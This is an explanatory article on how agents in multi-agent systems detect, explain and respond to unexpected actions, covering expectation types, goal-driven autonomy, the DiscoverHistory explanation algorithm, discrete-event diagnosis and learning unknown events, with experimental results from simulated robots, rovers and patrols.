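# Explaining unexpected actions in multi-agent systems, and using the explanations for monitoring

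## Agents, expectations and surprises

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A multi-agent system consists of several agents acting in one environment, with shared, separate or opposed goals. Examples include warehouse robots, the players in a strategy game, and a team of language models that exchange messages and call software tools. Eventually one of the agents does something that the others, or the people watching, did not expect, such as stopping, taking another route or handing over the wrong result. Researchers study how to detect and explain such actions, and how to use the explanations to monitor and correct the group. The work comes from automated planning, case-based reasoning, fault diagnosis and, most recently, the engineering of language-model teams. These fields sometimes use the same terms in different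 senses, so an example helps to define them.

For example, an office building might have two delivery robots, A and B, and a dispatcher program that assigns the parcels. Robot A carries a parcel from the depot on the ground floor to a shelf on the third floor, then goes back down for the next one. Robot B stays on the third floor and takes parcels from the shelf to the rooms on their labels. The dispatcher's only information is what the robots report.

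*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides an agent's world into a physical part, such as roads, obstacles and weather, and a social part, which includes other agents and the rules that apply to them. The agent's inputs divide in the same way, into sensor readings and messages. Both kinds of input are incomplete. Under partial observability, an agent sees only part of the true state of the world, which Oliehoek and Visser (2010) attribute to sensors that are noisy or limited in range. Robot A, for example, cannot see the shelf from the lift. Robot B's tray camera shows an empty tray both before it has fetched a parcel and after it has delivered one, but the right next action differs between the two. Oliehoek and Visser call this perceptual aliasing.

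Planning programs describe an action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold beforehand, and its effects, the facts it adds to or deletes from the state of the world. An agent can perform action a in state s if every precondition of a holds in s. Performing a removes the facts in del(a) from s and then adds those in add(a), which gives the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions, four in Robot A's case, that leads by repeated use of this rule from the current state to one in which the goal holds.

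| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the parcel | A at depot, parcel at depot | A holds parcel | parcel at depot |
| 2. Ride up | A at depot, lift works | A on floor 3 | A at depot |
| 3. Shelve the parcel | A on floor 3, A holds parcel | parcel on shelf | A holds parcel |
| 4. Ride down | A on floor 3, lift works | A at depot | A on floor 3 |

### Five words that come apart

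A monitor is a process that compares behaviour with expectations, while a system runs or afterwards from its records. An expectation is what the monitor predicts or requires of the next observation or action. A discrepancy is a mismatch between an expectation and what the monitor observes. An anomaly is behaviour that departs from a learned or assumed model of normal behaviour. A fault is a defect in an agent, sensor, message or action that can produce a failure. A failure occurs when a task is not achieved or a required relation between agents is not maintained.

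All of these may occur together in a bad delivery, but each can also occur alone. Suppose robot A finds the lift full and waits for the next one, so it arrives at 10:07 instead of 10:05, as the dispatcher predicted. This is a discrepancy but not an anomaly, because lifts are often full. Nothing is defective, and the parcel still gets there. Suppose instead that robot B reaches the right room by a corridor it has not used in its last thousand deliveries. A monitor that compares runs will report an anomaly. A monitor that checks only whether the parcel reached the room will find no discrepancy, because it has no expectation about corridors.

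A fault can remain in the system for years without any effect. The latch on B's tray may be so worn that it opens on a slope, but no parcel falls because the third floor is flat. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) call such a fault dormant in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. An active fault produces an error, which they define as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. Many errors never lead to one. For example, B's map may place the shelf half a metre too far to the left, but its camera may correct the position every time.

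Failures without any discrepancy are the hardest for a monitor to handle. If the dispatcher sends "room 321" where the label reads 312, both robots do what everyone predicts, and the parcel goes to the wrong person. A failure can also occur without a fault, at least as defined here. For example, the recipient may go home early, leaving nobody to take the parcel, even though every robot, sensor and message worked. Avižienis and colleagues would still look for a fault, because they use the word for the cause of any error, inside or outside the system. They also say a service has failed if it meets its specification but the specification did not describe what the system was for. A robot that leaves a parcel outside a locked door, as instructed, may have failed in that sense.

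Language-model agents can also make hidden errors. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), which covers how to operate such systems, notes that a run can end normally and still contain an anomaly, such as an invented reasoning step that makes the answer wrong. The survey distinguishes anomalies within a single agent (in its reasoning, planning, actions or memory) from anomalies between agents, where each agent may look sound when examined alone.

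### Where expectations come from

The most obvious source of expectations is the agent's own plan. Every action has stated effects, so the agent can use the plan to predict the result of each step. When the effects are numerical, exact predictions would cause constant false alarms, so some systems track an interval from step to step instead. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) uses fuel as an example. If the fuel level is now between l and u, and a journey of distance d burns f(d), the agent expects a level between l − f(d) and u − f(d) afterwards, and only a reading outside that range counts as a discrepancy.

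A language model has no table of preconditions and effects, but it can write down its predictions. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, had models produce up to five actions at a time, each with a short sentence stating its expected outcome. After each action, a checker compares that sentence with what the environment returns, using similarity in meaning for text and a model that can interpret pictures for images. If they match, the system takes the next action; otherwise it discards the rest of the batch and plans again. In one run, the model tried to move a glass cup into an oven and predicted a message confirming the move, but the environment replied that the oven was closed. An agent without the check went on to switch on the empty oven. In another run, which used camera images, a robot predicted that it would have picked up a pear, but there was no pear there.

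Across three sets of simulated household and science tasks, agents with the check used 29 to 35 per cent fewer tokens, weighted by price, than agents that stopped to think after every action, and did about as well. Agents that ran whole batches of actions unchecked did worse, scoring 83.58 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with 88.56 for agents with the check. Zhu and colleagues leave out expectations for actions such as looking or examining, because nobody can usefully predict what a search will find. They also note that when a result matches any expectation drawn from a plan, it shows that the action did what the agent thought it would do, but the strategy may still be wrong.

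Expectations can also come from a stated rule. The building's manager may forbid robots to enter the laboratory corridor, and a plan can achieve all its effects while breaking that rule. *R-HTN* (2026), a paper on planning agents that may depart from a user's instructions, treats such a directive as a test δ that is true of forbidden states. An immediate discrepancy exists when δ is true now, as when the robot is in the corridor. A projected discrepancy exists when δ will be true after the next n actions of the plan, as when the robot is still outside the corridor but about to enter it. The paper also describes an adaptive agent, which repairs its plan so that the next n actions avoid forbidden states and the plan still reaches the user's goal. The paper calls an agent "compliant" if it carries out the user's tasks without regard to the directive, so the term refers to compliance with the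 user rather than with the rule.

Expectations also come from what teammates should be doing together. Robots A and B should agree on which parcels are on their way. If A believes that the dispatcher has cancelled a delivery while B is still waiting for it, the robots violate this expectation, even though each may be following its own plan perfectly. Records of past runs supply expectations that nobody wrote down, such as how long B usually waits at the shelf.

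Vattam and colleagues list several more kinds of expectation in a survey in the 2013 workshop volume *Goal Reasoning*, edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila. A robot that enters a living room can expect a sofa and a television because it knows what living rooms contain. A simulated rover monitors one variable, its battery charge, and sets a goal to recharge when the charge falls below half. Other systems react to any new object of a given type, such as a room that was not on the map. These expectations do not depend on the current plan, so they can reveal opportunities as well as threats.

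### What each kind of expectation catches

An agent with a complete plan must still decide which of its predicted facts to check. Researchers have worked this out most carefully for goal-driven autonomy, a design in which an agent may change its goals as well as its plans when events surprise it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define the main options as follows.

Immediate expectations are that the effects of the action just performed hold and that the preconditions of the next action hold. For state expectations, the agent applies its action model step by step from the starting state and, after each action, compares the whole predicted state with the whole observed state. Informed expectations lie between these and cover only what the plan has brought about so far. The agent begins with an empty set and, after each action, removes what the action deletes and adds what it adds. For robot A, the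 set is {A holds parcel} after loading, {A holds parcel, A on floor 3} after the ride up, and {A on floor 3, parcel on shelf} after shelving.

Goal regression works backwards from the goal g. The conditions required after the last action are reg(n) = g, and those required at each earlier point are reg(i−1) = (reg(i) − add(aᵢ)) ∪ pre(aᵢ), which removes what the action will supply and adds what it needs. If A's goal is to have the parcel on the shelf and itself back at the depot, the conditions just before the ride down are {parcel on shelf, A on floor 3, lift works}. This is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the rest of the plan will succeed, but the agent can compute it only if it has a full plan and knows the goal. For an agent that has the plan but not the goal, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe "Goldilocks" expectations, which regress from the accumulated effects of the whole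 plan instead of the goal.

Four mishaps separate these options, assuming that robot A can query cameras elsewhere in the building.

| Event | Immediate | Whole state | Accumulated effects | Regression from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel slips off the tray during loading | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| A passer-by takes the parcel from the shelf while A rides down | missed | caught | caught | caught |
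| The lift breaks down just after A leaves it on floor 3 | caught only when A turns back | caught | caught only when A turns back | caught |
| Someone spills water on floor 5, where A has no business | ignored | reported | ignored | ignored |

The stolen parcel is like an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues in which an agent switches on a beacon and an opponent later switches it off. An agent that checks only its latest action never discovers that the beacon is off. The spilled water is like their example of a patch of mud beside the route. An agent that checks the whole state reports the mud, even though it has no reason to change course.

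The accumulated effects do not include the fact that the lift works, because it worked from the start and no action of A's made it work. An agent with informed expectations therefore notices that the lift has broken only through the separate check on the next action's preconditions. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, state that whenever the accumulated effects hold, the regressed conditions hold too. This follows from the definitions only if the facts the plan inherited from its starting state do not change.

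Dannenhauer and colleagues tested how the choice of expectations affects whether an agent reaches its goals and how much sensing it needs. In one simulated world, an agent has to keep enough beacons, fires or flares alight to make a signal, while wind and breakdowns put them out. In another, it builds a ten-block tower while agents it cannot see take blocks away. Each check of something out of view counts as one unit of sensing. Over 1,000 random scenarios in each world, agents with immediate expectations missed most of their goals and stopped, believing they had reached them. Agents that checked everything they remembered and agents that checked accumulated effects all reached their goals, but the latter needed much less sensing.

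In a further experiment, every agent verified its goal before stopping, so all of them eventually succeeded and differed only in how much sensing they used. In the beacon world, checking accumulated effects after each action took 9.63 per cent of the maximum possible sensing, against 15.68 for immediate expectations. In the block world, checking accumulated effects took more on average, 20.38 per cent against 16.04. Checking only after every fifth action took less than either method, with 3.22 per cent in the beacon world and 4.64 in the block world. Waiting for twenty actions increased sensing again, because agents more often wrongly believed that they had finished. The best interval presumably depends on how fast the world changes, which the experimenters set themselves.

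None of this transfers directly to a team. In the earlier example, robot B takes the parcel from the shelf while robot A is riding down. A's accumulated effects still include "parcel on shelf", so A registers a discrepancy even though the team is doing what it should. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that, as of 2019, researchers had not defined any of these expectations for concurrent actions. A monitor for several agents needs information about what the other agents are supposed to do, or it will treat their cooperative actions as interference.

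### When a discrepancy is a problem

An agent that investigates every mismatch may never finish its work. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a roommate who unexpectedly plays loud music. The same surprise is a problem if the other roommate's goal is to prepare for an exam, but not if it is to do her laundry.

Their formal definition has four conditions. (They write "anomaly" for any difference between the expected and the observed state, which is a discrepancy in the vocabulary used here.) A discrepancy d is a problem if:

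- d holds in the current state and did not hold in the expected state;
- d restricts some goal g on the agent's agenda, meaning that no plan can achieve g without first removing d;
- an explanation derives d from a root cause ω;
- ω is not itself something that the agent intended.

By this definition, the broken lift is a problem for robot A, which needs it to return to the depot. It becomes a problem for robot B, which never leaves the third floor, only when the shelf runs empty. Members of a team can therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether anything is wrong.

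Kondrakunta and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from two known areas of a harbour. On the way, it finds mines where it expected none. It ignores one outside the shipping lane but adds the removal of another, inside the lane, to its agenda. The example fits the definition only loosely. The printed agenda contains clearing the two areas and returning home, and the mine in the lane blocks neither, so the ships' safe passage has to count as an unlisted goal.

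Kondrakunta and colleagues report the comparison in a later version of the paper, with six ships per scenario and results averaged over ten runs. A baseline agent ignored all surprises, an "eager" agent dealt with every one, and a selective agent dealt only with problems. When the ships set out half a second or a second of simulated time after the vehicle, and mines were fairly dense, the selective agent did better than the eager one by two ships. With few mines, the two performed almost identically. In a second simulation, in which the head of an institution responds to staff disagreements on a limited budget, the eager agent was slightly ahead for a while and then ran out of money. The modest but plausible conclusion is that being selective helps when time or money is short.

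The weak point is that the agent treats a surprise as harmless if it finds no match in a small library of explanations that the researchers wrote by hand. It would therefore dismiss a real danger that the library didn't cover.

### Detection, explanation, response

Dannenhauer and colleagues describe goal-driven autonomy as a four-step cycle in which the agent detects a discrepancy, explains it, formulates new goals based on the explanation, and selects the goal to pursue next. The last three steps run only if the agent detects a discrepancy. Cox, in a volume edited by Aha and colleagues, illustrates the cycle with a mother whose normally calm baby cries in public. The crying is a discrepancy because she expected the baby to be calm. Either hunger or a dirty nappy could explain it, so she checks the nappy and settles on hunger. Her new goal is that the baby should not be hungry, and her plan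 is to get a bottle and feed the baby.

Getting from an explanation to a goal is rarely that easy. In another of Cox's examples, a freight company's aircraft stand full at the airport because the workers who unload them are on strike over bad conditions and low pay. Removing any of several causes might get the aircraft unloaded: the company could raise wages, improve conditions or bring in other workers. Cox suggests asking why the workers have chosen to stop now. They unloaded aircraft for the same wages before, which points towards the conditions.

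Sometimes an agent must respond before it has an explanation. In the same volume, Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated driver that starts a turn on ice. Under its ordinary control, it turns the wheel further and hits a building. With a layer that reacts to failed predictions, it suspends the goal of following the route, steers in the direction of the slide and brakes until it regains control. Afterwards it compares the situation with normal driving, classes ice as a hazard, and uses this explanation to drive around the next patch. Failure to find an explanation is also informative. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe "metacognitive" expectations, which an agent has about its own processes. One is that trying to explain a discrepancy should yield an explanation. If it does not, the agent has reason to doubt its model of the world, as when a car with a mechanical defect stops much sooner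 than its model of braking predicts.

What counts as a good explanation depends on who will use it. Kondrakunta and colleagues distinguish internal explanations, which an agent generates for its own needs, from external ones, which describe its surprising behaviour to others. Robot A, facing the dead lift, needs to know just enough to choose between waiting and taking the goods lift. Robot B needs to know that no parcels will come for a while, but not the electrical details. The developer needs to know which component or message went wrong in order to repair it. For language-model agents, the repair is often a correction to the agent's reasoning, tool calls or plan while it works. *Agent System Operations* (2026) contrasts such corrections with the usual remedies of computer operations, such as switching to another machine, and includes human approval among the ways to check a plan. The human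 supervisor who gives that approval has to decide whether to let the robots carry on, and so needs to know what the surprising action was for and what will probably happen next.

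## Explaining a surprise by reconstructing what happened

In May 2005, NASA's rover Opportunity was crossing a dune on Mars and moving less than its operators expected. They could not see all of the ground around it, but they assumed it was stuck in loose soil and used that assumption to make a new plan for getting it out. Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk (2012) begin *DiscoverHistory* with this episode because they wanted their algorithm, also called DiscoverHistory, to do what the operators did.

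Abduction is inference from an observation to assumptions that would account for it. The survey *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes the simplest case, in which a single event α turns the facts b, known at time t, into the facts b′, known at time t + 1. The candidates are all events α for which b′ ⊆ prog(b, α), where prog(b, α) is the set of facts that hold after α happens in b. The survey calls this inference "explanation" when α is exogenous, meaning that the agent doing the explaining did not cause it.

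A single event is often not enough to explain a surprise. The shelf on the third floor may be empty because of something that happened six observations ago and has had other effects since. DiscoverHistory therefore looks for a history that leads from the starting state to everything the agent has seen. It builds each history from general descriptions of what actions and events do, unlike systems that adapt the explanation of a similar past case.

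### What a history contains

The 2012 version dealt only with natural events, such as a wheel sinking into sand. *Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain* (Molineaux and Aha, 2015) extended it to the actions of other agents. The paper defines an explanation as χ = (O, R, C). O is a set of occurrences, each an observation, an action or an event. R orders them, where o ≺ o′ means o came before o′. C contains constraints on variables, for example that a person's destination is not his starting point. O always includes the agent's own actions and observations, and the agent infers the rest.

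Variables let the agent leave a detail open. If a parcel is missing from the shelf, the history can contain the action "x took the parcel" with the constraint that x is not robot A. Molineaux and Aha call such an action ambiguous. Without variables, the agent would need a separate history for every person in the building, and if a hidden quantity is continuous, such as a position, the number of histories may be infinite.

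An inconsistency consists of a fact and two occurrences, o and o′. The fact has one value immediately after o and a different value immediately before o′, and no occurrence between them in the history involves the fact. For an action or event, the values before it come from its preconditions and the values after it from its effects. An observation gives the values both before and after it. Suppose robot A shelves a parcel, and the next occurrence in the history is an observation of an empty shelf. The effect "parcel on shelf" then contradicts the observation.

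A fact can also contradict a default. DiscoverHistory gives every hidden fact a default value until the evidence requires another, and in the 2012 version that value is always "false". Molineaux and colleagues argue, for example, that a rover that assumed sand pits everywhere might never move, so it should assume the ground is safe and be ready to revise that assumption.

### Why events need a trigger and actions do not

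In this model, an event happens automatically as soon as all its preconditions hold. An action also needs its performer to intend it. A history must therefore give every event a proximate cause, which is an earlier occurrence that made one of the event's preconditions true, with no other occurrence in between. Without one, the event should already have happened. An action by another agent needs no such cause, because its preconditions only make it possible. Robot B, for example, may take a parcel from the shelf one second after it arrives or an hour later.

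Molineaux and Aha call an explanation strictly plausible if it meets seven conditions:

- It contains no inconsistencies.
- Every event has a proximate cause.
- Simultaneous occurrences do not contradict each other in their preconditions or effects.
- If all the preconditions of an event hold at some point, the event is in the history at that point.
- Any two occurrences are either ordered or simultaneous.
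- Every action outside the agent's own record belongs to another agent.
- No variable is left open.

They also define a weaker standard, ambiguous plausibility, which the algorithm uses in practice. This standard allows open variables as long as some choice of values satisfies the constraints, and it allows inconsistencies that such a choice would remove.

The fourth condition prevents the agent from accepting an incomplete explanation. Suppose B explains a missing parcel by assuming that somebody left through the fire door, which always sets off an alarm when opened. The history must then include the alarm, so the explanation fails if B's microphone picked up nothing.

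Treating events as automatic also lets the agent work out exactly when an event must have happened, which leaves fewer histories to consider. It keeps the descriptions of actions shorter, too. If events were written into them as conditional effects, each description would have to cover every chain of events the action might start, and Molineaux and colleagues calculate that its size would grow exponentially with the number of events.

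Automatic events limit how freely the algorithm can construct explanations, but other agents' actions restore much of that freedom. The algorithm may insert such an action wherever its preconditions hold, so it can explain almost any change that an agent could have made by assuming that one did. The plausibility conditions allow these explanations, and only their cost counts against them.

### Repairing a history

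DiscoverHistory takes a history that contains an inconsistency and returns several new histories, each repairing the inconsistency in a different way. A search procedure then picks one of the new histories and repeats the step. A repair may create further inconsistencies, so the number of inconsistencies can rise before it falls.

Molineaux and colleagues illustrate the basic repairs with a simulated rover at location L0 that receives a command to drive east to L1. The model predicts a movement event, but the rover is still at L0 in the next observation.

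The algorithm can add an event, a second movement after the predicted one, that would take the rover away from L1 again. But this movement requires the rover to be trying to move, and by then it has stopped trying, so the repair leads to a new inconsistency.

The algorithm can also remove the predicted movement. Because events happen automatically when their preconditions hold, it must then identify a precondition that failed. One possibility is that the rover was not at L0, which contradicts an earlier observation. Another is that there was a pit at L0.

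The rover therefore revises its assumptions about the starting state. It cannot observe pits and had assumed there were none. If there was a pit at L0 all along, the history is consistent again, and the rover can plan to dig itself out.

The 2015 version can add or remove other agents' actions as well as events. It can also bind a variable, for instance by identifying the x who took the parcel as robot B, or settle an order that the history leaves open. If a history includes a cleaner emptying the shelf at an unspecified time, and an observation shows a parcel there, the algorithm can place the emptying after the observation. It never removes the agent's own actions or observations. To avoid loops, it also never removes anything it added earlier in the same search.

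The 2012 version of the algorithm chose arbitrarily which inconsistency to resolve next. With several agents there are many more possible histories, so the later version starts with any inconsistency that has only one repair or none. It then takes those involving the newest assumption, then the newest event, then occurrences without a definite place in the sequence, and leaves ambiguous inconsistencies until last. Molineaux and Aha designed this order to settle quickly on one assumed action and when it happened. The algorithm can then add every event that follows automatically from that action, which often resolves several other inconsistencies. They call this step event projection.

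### The cost of a history

The 2012 version preferred the history that needed the fewest changes. The 2015 version always continued the search from the history with the lowest cost, which was the sum of five terms.

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Age | Number of observations since the earliest occurrence added in this search |
| Precedence ambiguity | For each action or event, the number of observations to which it has no definite order |
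| Assumptions | 10 for each assumed action or assumption about the starting state |
| Search depth | Number of steps taken so far in the search |
| Event load | 6 for each event added as a hypothesis |

Age reflects the belief that the agent would probably have noticed an old mistake sooner. The penalty for assumptions favours simple histories. Depth and event load mainly keep the search short and have little to do with whether a history is true. The search stops at the first history that is ambiguously plausible, which may not be the best one.

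In a simulation example from Molineaux and Aha, a robot carrying equipment for an army patrol is following the team leader, member1. Its fourth observation contains two surprises about another soldier, member2. He should be at the starting point, but the robot observes him at an unnamed location and on a road labelled route1.

The only repair that can account for the reported location is to add an event in which the robot received an update from member2's GPS transponder between the third and fourth observations. The algorithm also adds the event's preconditions, which are that member2 was really at an unnamed location and was following some route r. Neither precondition fits the history so far, which has him at the start and on no route. The next step produces three candidates.

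| New assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| Member2 set off along route r | 2 (precedence) + 10 (assumption) + 2 (depth) + 6 (event) = 20 |
| Member2 was already on route r at the beginning | 3 (age) + 10 (assumption) + 2 (depth) + 6 (event) = 21 |
| The "route" r is no route at all | 2 (depth) + 6 (event) = 8 |

Molineaux and Aha write that this step repairs the contradiction about member2's location, but all three of the repairs they print concern his route.

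The candidate with a cost of 8 is wrong. The fourth observation requires the GPS update to have reported route1, which is impossible if member2 is on no route. The candidate's cost is low only because it assumes nothing new, and the search has to take further steps on it before the contradiction counts against it. The algorithm uses cost to decide where to search next, and a low cost does not make a history likely to be true.

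After more searching, the robot arrives at a history in which member2 left the starting point along route1 between the third and fourth observations. This history has a cost of 20: 10 for the assumed action, 4 for depth and 6 for the GPS event. Event projection then adds that the other two soldiers saw him go, which raises the cost to 21. His destination is unspecified until later observations reveal it. The action also has an activity number that the robot will never learn, but nothing the robot can observe depends on it. The history does not include member2's reason for leaving, but Molineaux and Aha suggest that a separate program could look for plans that contain the inferred actions.

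### Does explaining help?

Molineaux and colleagues tested the 2012 version by comparing two agents that were identical except that only one explained its surprises. When a prediction failed, the other simply replanned from the latest observation. In one simulation, three rovers crossed a six-by-six grid with hidden sand, pits and winds that could disrupt their compasses. In the other, three satellites had to take eight images despite hidden fuel leaks, faulty motors and exploding stars that damaged their instruments.

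Over 25 random problems in each simulation, the explaining agent achieved 78.7 per cent of its goals with the rovers and 76.0 per cent with the satellites, while the other agent achieved 65.3 and 52.5 per cent. When Molineaux and colleagues removed all the hidden hazards from the rover world, both agents achieved all their goals. When they raised the probability of each hazard from 0.1 to 0.3, both did worse, but the explaining agent achieved goals 50 per cent more often than the other. This is good evidence that the explanations caused the improvement, at least in worlds designed so that hidden facts cause the failures. The experiment did not involve other agents with their own intentions.

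The 2015 experiment used the patrol simulation, with three soldiers who often changed their plans and did not always act in the same order. A typical state had about 400 facts, and by the end of a run the robot's explanation usually contained more than 100 actions and 400 events. Molineaux and Aha ran each condition 10 times from the same starting state.

For comparison, Molineaux and Aha built an explanation generator that works forwards. After each observation, it extends every history it holds with each action that could have happened, works out the consequences and discards the histories that don't fit the observation. With unlimited memory, it would be more accurate than DiscoverHistory, but in tests it always ran out of memory. They therefore limited it to 10 or 30 histories, chosen at random from those that fitted.

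DiscoverHistory took 2.2 seconds per observation, while the baselines took 45.2 seconds with 10 histories and 176.1 with 30. Observations arrived about every 45 seconds, so the smaller baseline would have left the robot almost no time for anything else, and the larger one would have fallen steadily behind.

Molineaux and Aha also compared the inferred actions and events with what had happened. They measured precision, the share of inferred occurrences that were real, and recall, the share of real occurrences that the agent inferred. An occurrence with some details left open earned partial credit. DiscoverHistory scored about as well as the baseline with 30 histories until late in the runs, when it moved ahead. Its lead was reliable after 36 observations for precision and 63 for recall. Each agent was scored on its most accurate explanation, which probably favours the baselines, because a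 robot holding 30 histories couldn't identify the most accurate one.

Recall was never far above 0.8 in any condition. Some of the soldiers' actions took place away from the robot and left no traces it could observe. Later observations may reveal a few of these, but a better search would not recover the rest. The gain in speed is large enough to be convincing, although the researchers measured it in one simulation, against a baseline they built themselves.

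### The older tradition of diagnosis

Engineers had been reconstructing hidden events since the 1990s in a field called the diagnosis of discrete-event systems. Such a system has separate states and moves between them when events occur. *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1996) models failures as events that no sensor reports. In one example with a pump, a valve and a controller, two sensors measure pressure at the pump and flow through the valve. If the valve sticks shut while the pump is off, neither reading changes. If the controller later commands the valve to open and starts the pump, the sensors show pressure but no flow, which reveals the stuck valve.

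Sampath and colleagues build a machine called a diagnoser from the model. After each observable event, it lists the states the system may be in and the failures that may have led there. They call a system diagnosable, roughly, if the diagnoser can detect every failure within a finite delay. They analyse two heating and ventilation systems and find that only one is diagnosable. Engineers can check diagnosability before they switch a system on. The DiscoverHistory papers offer no such check, so only experiments revealed the limit on recall in the patrol simulation.

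Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith (2010), in *Diagnosis as Planning Revisited*, connect this tradition with planning. A diagnoser looks for events that lead from a past state to the observations, much as a planner looks for actions that reach a goal. They prove a formal correspondence between the two tasks, which allows fast planning programs to compute diagnoses. Their work inspired the baseline in the 2015 experiment.

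DiscoverHistory differs from this work mainly in that it separates actions from events. This shows which agent is responsible for what, and which consequences nobody could have avoided. DiscoverHistory also assumes that the agent sees only parts of states and never the actions or events themselves, whereas Sampath's diagnoser observes commands directly. Molineaux and colleagues add that earlier systems that combined diagnosis with plan execution could not withdraw an event once they had assumed it. A robot that keeps receiving new observations often needs to withdraw such assumptions.

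Grastien, Haslum and Thiébaux (2023), in *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, give a definition that covers circuits as well as changing systems. They first decide what a diagnosis should contain, such as a set of faults, the number of times each occurred, or their order. Each possible answer is a hypothesis. The diagnosis is

Δ = {δ ∈ H | there is a behaviour σ in the model such that o(σ) is true and hypo(σ) = δ},

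where H is the set of hypotheses, o(σ) means that σ agrees with the observation, and hypo(σ) is the hypothesis that describes σ. A preference order then removes every candidate for which a better one exists, for example one with fewer faults. This asks only that a candidate be compatible with the observation. DiscoverHistory asks for more, because its histories have to imply what the agent saw.

### Several histories that fit equally well

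Grastien and colleagues return every candidate that remains after applying the preference order. In one of their examples, an employment database records that worker 1370 started a job with employer 8274, left it, had the terms of that same job changed, and then left it again. But the terms of a job can't change after it has ended. The change may really have been a new start with the same employer, or the first departure may be a mistake and a later record may have a wrong detail. The data aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct, so Grastien and colleagues want the program to give a human all the minimal corrections to choose from.

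DiscoverHistory breaks such ties arbitrarily. The 2012 version collects all the histories that need the fewest repairs, and the agent adopts the first one in the list. The 2015 version stops searching as soon as it finds a history that is good enough.

Open variables solve part of the problem. "Somebody took the parcel" covers every possible thief in a single history. But it does not cover somebody turning the shelf camera towards the wall, which is a different type of action. If either could have happened between the same two observations, each history assumes one action, and the two can rank equally. Robot B may report a theft because its search reached that history first.

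An agent with time to spare can look for more evidence. Baier, Mombourquette and McIlraith, in *Diagnostic Problem Solving via Planning with Ontic and Epistemic Goals*, treat planning and running tests to distinguish between diagnoses as part of diagnosis. Robot B could drive to the shelf and look, or it could keep both histories and see which one later observations support. Either way, the explanation generator has to return more than one explanation.

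### Costs set by hand

Molineaux and Aha chose weights of 10 for an assumption and 6 for an event because these values gave the main cost terms similar ranges in the patrol simulation. They acknowledge that the weights may matter in other domains and need more study.

They could matter a lot in long runs. Suppose one fact about the starting state was wrong, but it first causes a surprise after 40 observations. Correcting it adds 40 penalty points for age and 10 for the assumption. Assuming that other agents performed four actions since the last observation adds 40 points for the assumptions and only a few for depth. The search will therefore explore explanations with four assumed actions before it considers the one early mistake. This may be sensible on a patrol, where soldiers act all the time. In an office building with an outdated map, it would lead the robot to attribute the map's errors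 to other agents' actions.

Weights learned from data would avoid some of this guesswork. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns how its surroundings change by themselves, as when a jug fills under a running tap. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must continue to hold, and an effect. It also has a weight W for how strongly the conditions bring about the effect, and a probability distribution over the delay. The robot estimates W and the delays by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the runs it has recorded.

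The delays also correct a simplification in DiscoverHistory, where events follow their causes instantly. A kettle takes time to boil, so a history that requires it to boil at once would be wrong. Liang and colleagues built their model for planning and found that it outperformed a range of other methods in five simulated tabletop worlds. An explaining agent could use the same probabilities to rank histories. They would help less in explaining other agents' decisions, because the model describes processes that run by themselves once their conditions hold.

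### Events missing from the model

Every method described so far assumes that the agent knows what kinds of event can happen. Grastien and colleagues state this assumption, requiring the model to allow every way the system can behave. When the true event is missing from the model, the search may find nothing, or find a false history made of events the agent does know.

In *Learning Unknown Event Models*, Molineaux and Aha (2014) describe FoolMeTwice, an agent that learns from failed explanations. It uses a version of DiscoverHistory that can patch an inconsistency by assuming that an unknown event changed the fact in question. Each patch adds a penalty of 10, compared with 1 for an ordinary repair, so the search uses as few patches as possible. The history with the lowest total penalty shows roughly when the unknown event occurred and what it did.

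The agent still has to learn what triggers the event. For each patch, it collects the states between the last moment when the fact had its old value and the first moment when it had the new one. At least one state in each interval should have triggered the event, and no state outside the intervals did, so a learning program searches for a condition that is true of at least one state in each interval and of none outside. Molineaux and Aha take an example from *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup suddenly sinks into the ground. The agent might learn that she starts sinking whenever she is not already sinking and her location is sandy. It adds this rule to its model and uses it for planning and explanation. If the rule later makes false predictions, the agent can drop it with a penalty of 5 and learn again.

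They tested FoolMeTwice in two simulated worlds, each with one event missing from the agent's model. In one, a satellite's lens breaks when it photographs an object that is too bright. In the other, a robot moves at half speed through mud it cannot see, although it receives a signal when it enters a square next to a muddy one. After one training scenario, the agent completed its tasks significantly faster. After five, it had made more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement, measured against an agent with a complete model. Its computing time did not always fall, because some of the early rules in the satellite world were slow to evaluate.

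Because a patch carries a high penalty, the agent may explain a new event with a long chain of familiar ones and learn nothing. A history with nine ordinary repairs, for example, has a penalty of 9, which is still less than the penalty for a single patch. The opposite mistake happens when the search fails only because it ran out of time. The agent then concludes that its model is incomplete and learns an event that doesn't exist. Molineaux and Aha acknowledge both problems. They also limit their results to events that follow automatically from their conditions, and say that the results do not extend to deliberate actions. This is a serious gap for a team, because a colleague who does something new is not following a fixed rule that the agent could learn in this way.

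Language models can propose candidate rules from general knowledge. In ExoPredicator, a language model suggests a few possible processes for each group of similar changes, and the robot keeps the one that best balances fitting the data with being short. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find hidden rules in office software. In one example, an agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee, Alice. The software confirms the assignment but also changes the equipment's priority without reporting it, which causes a later transfer to break company policy.

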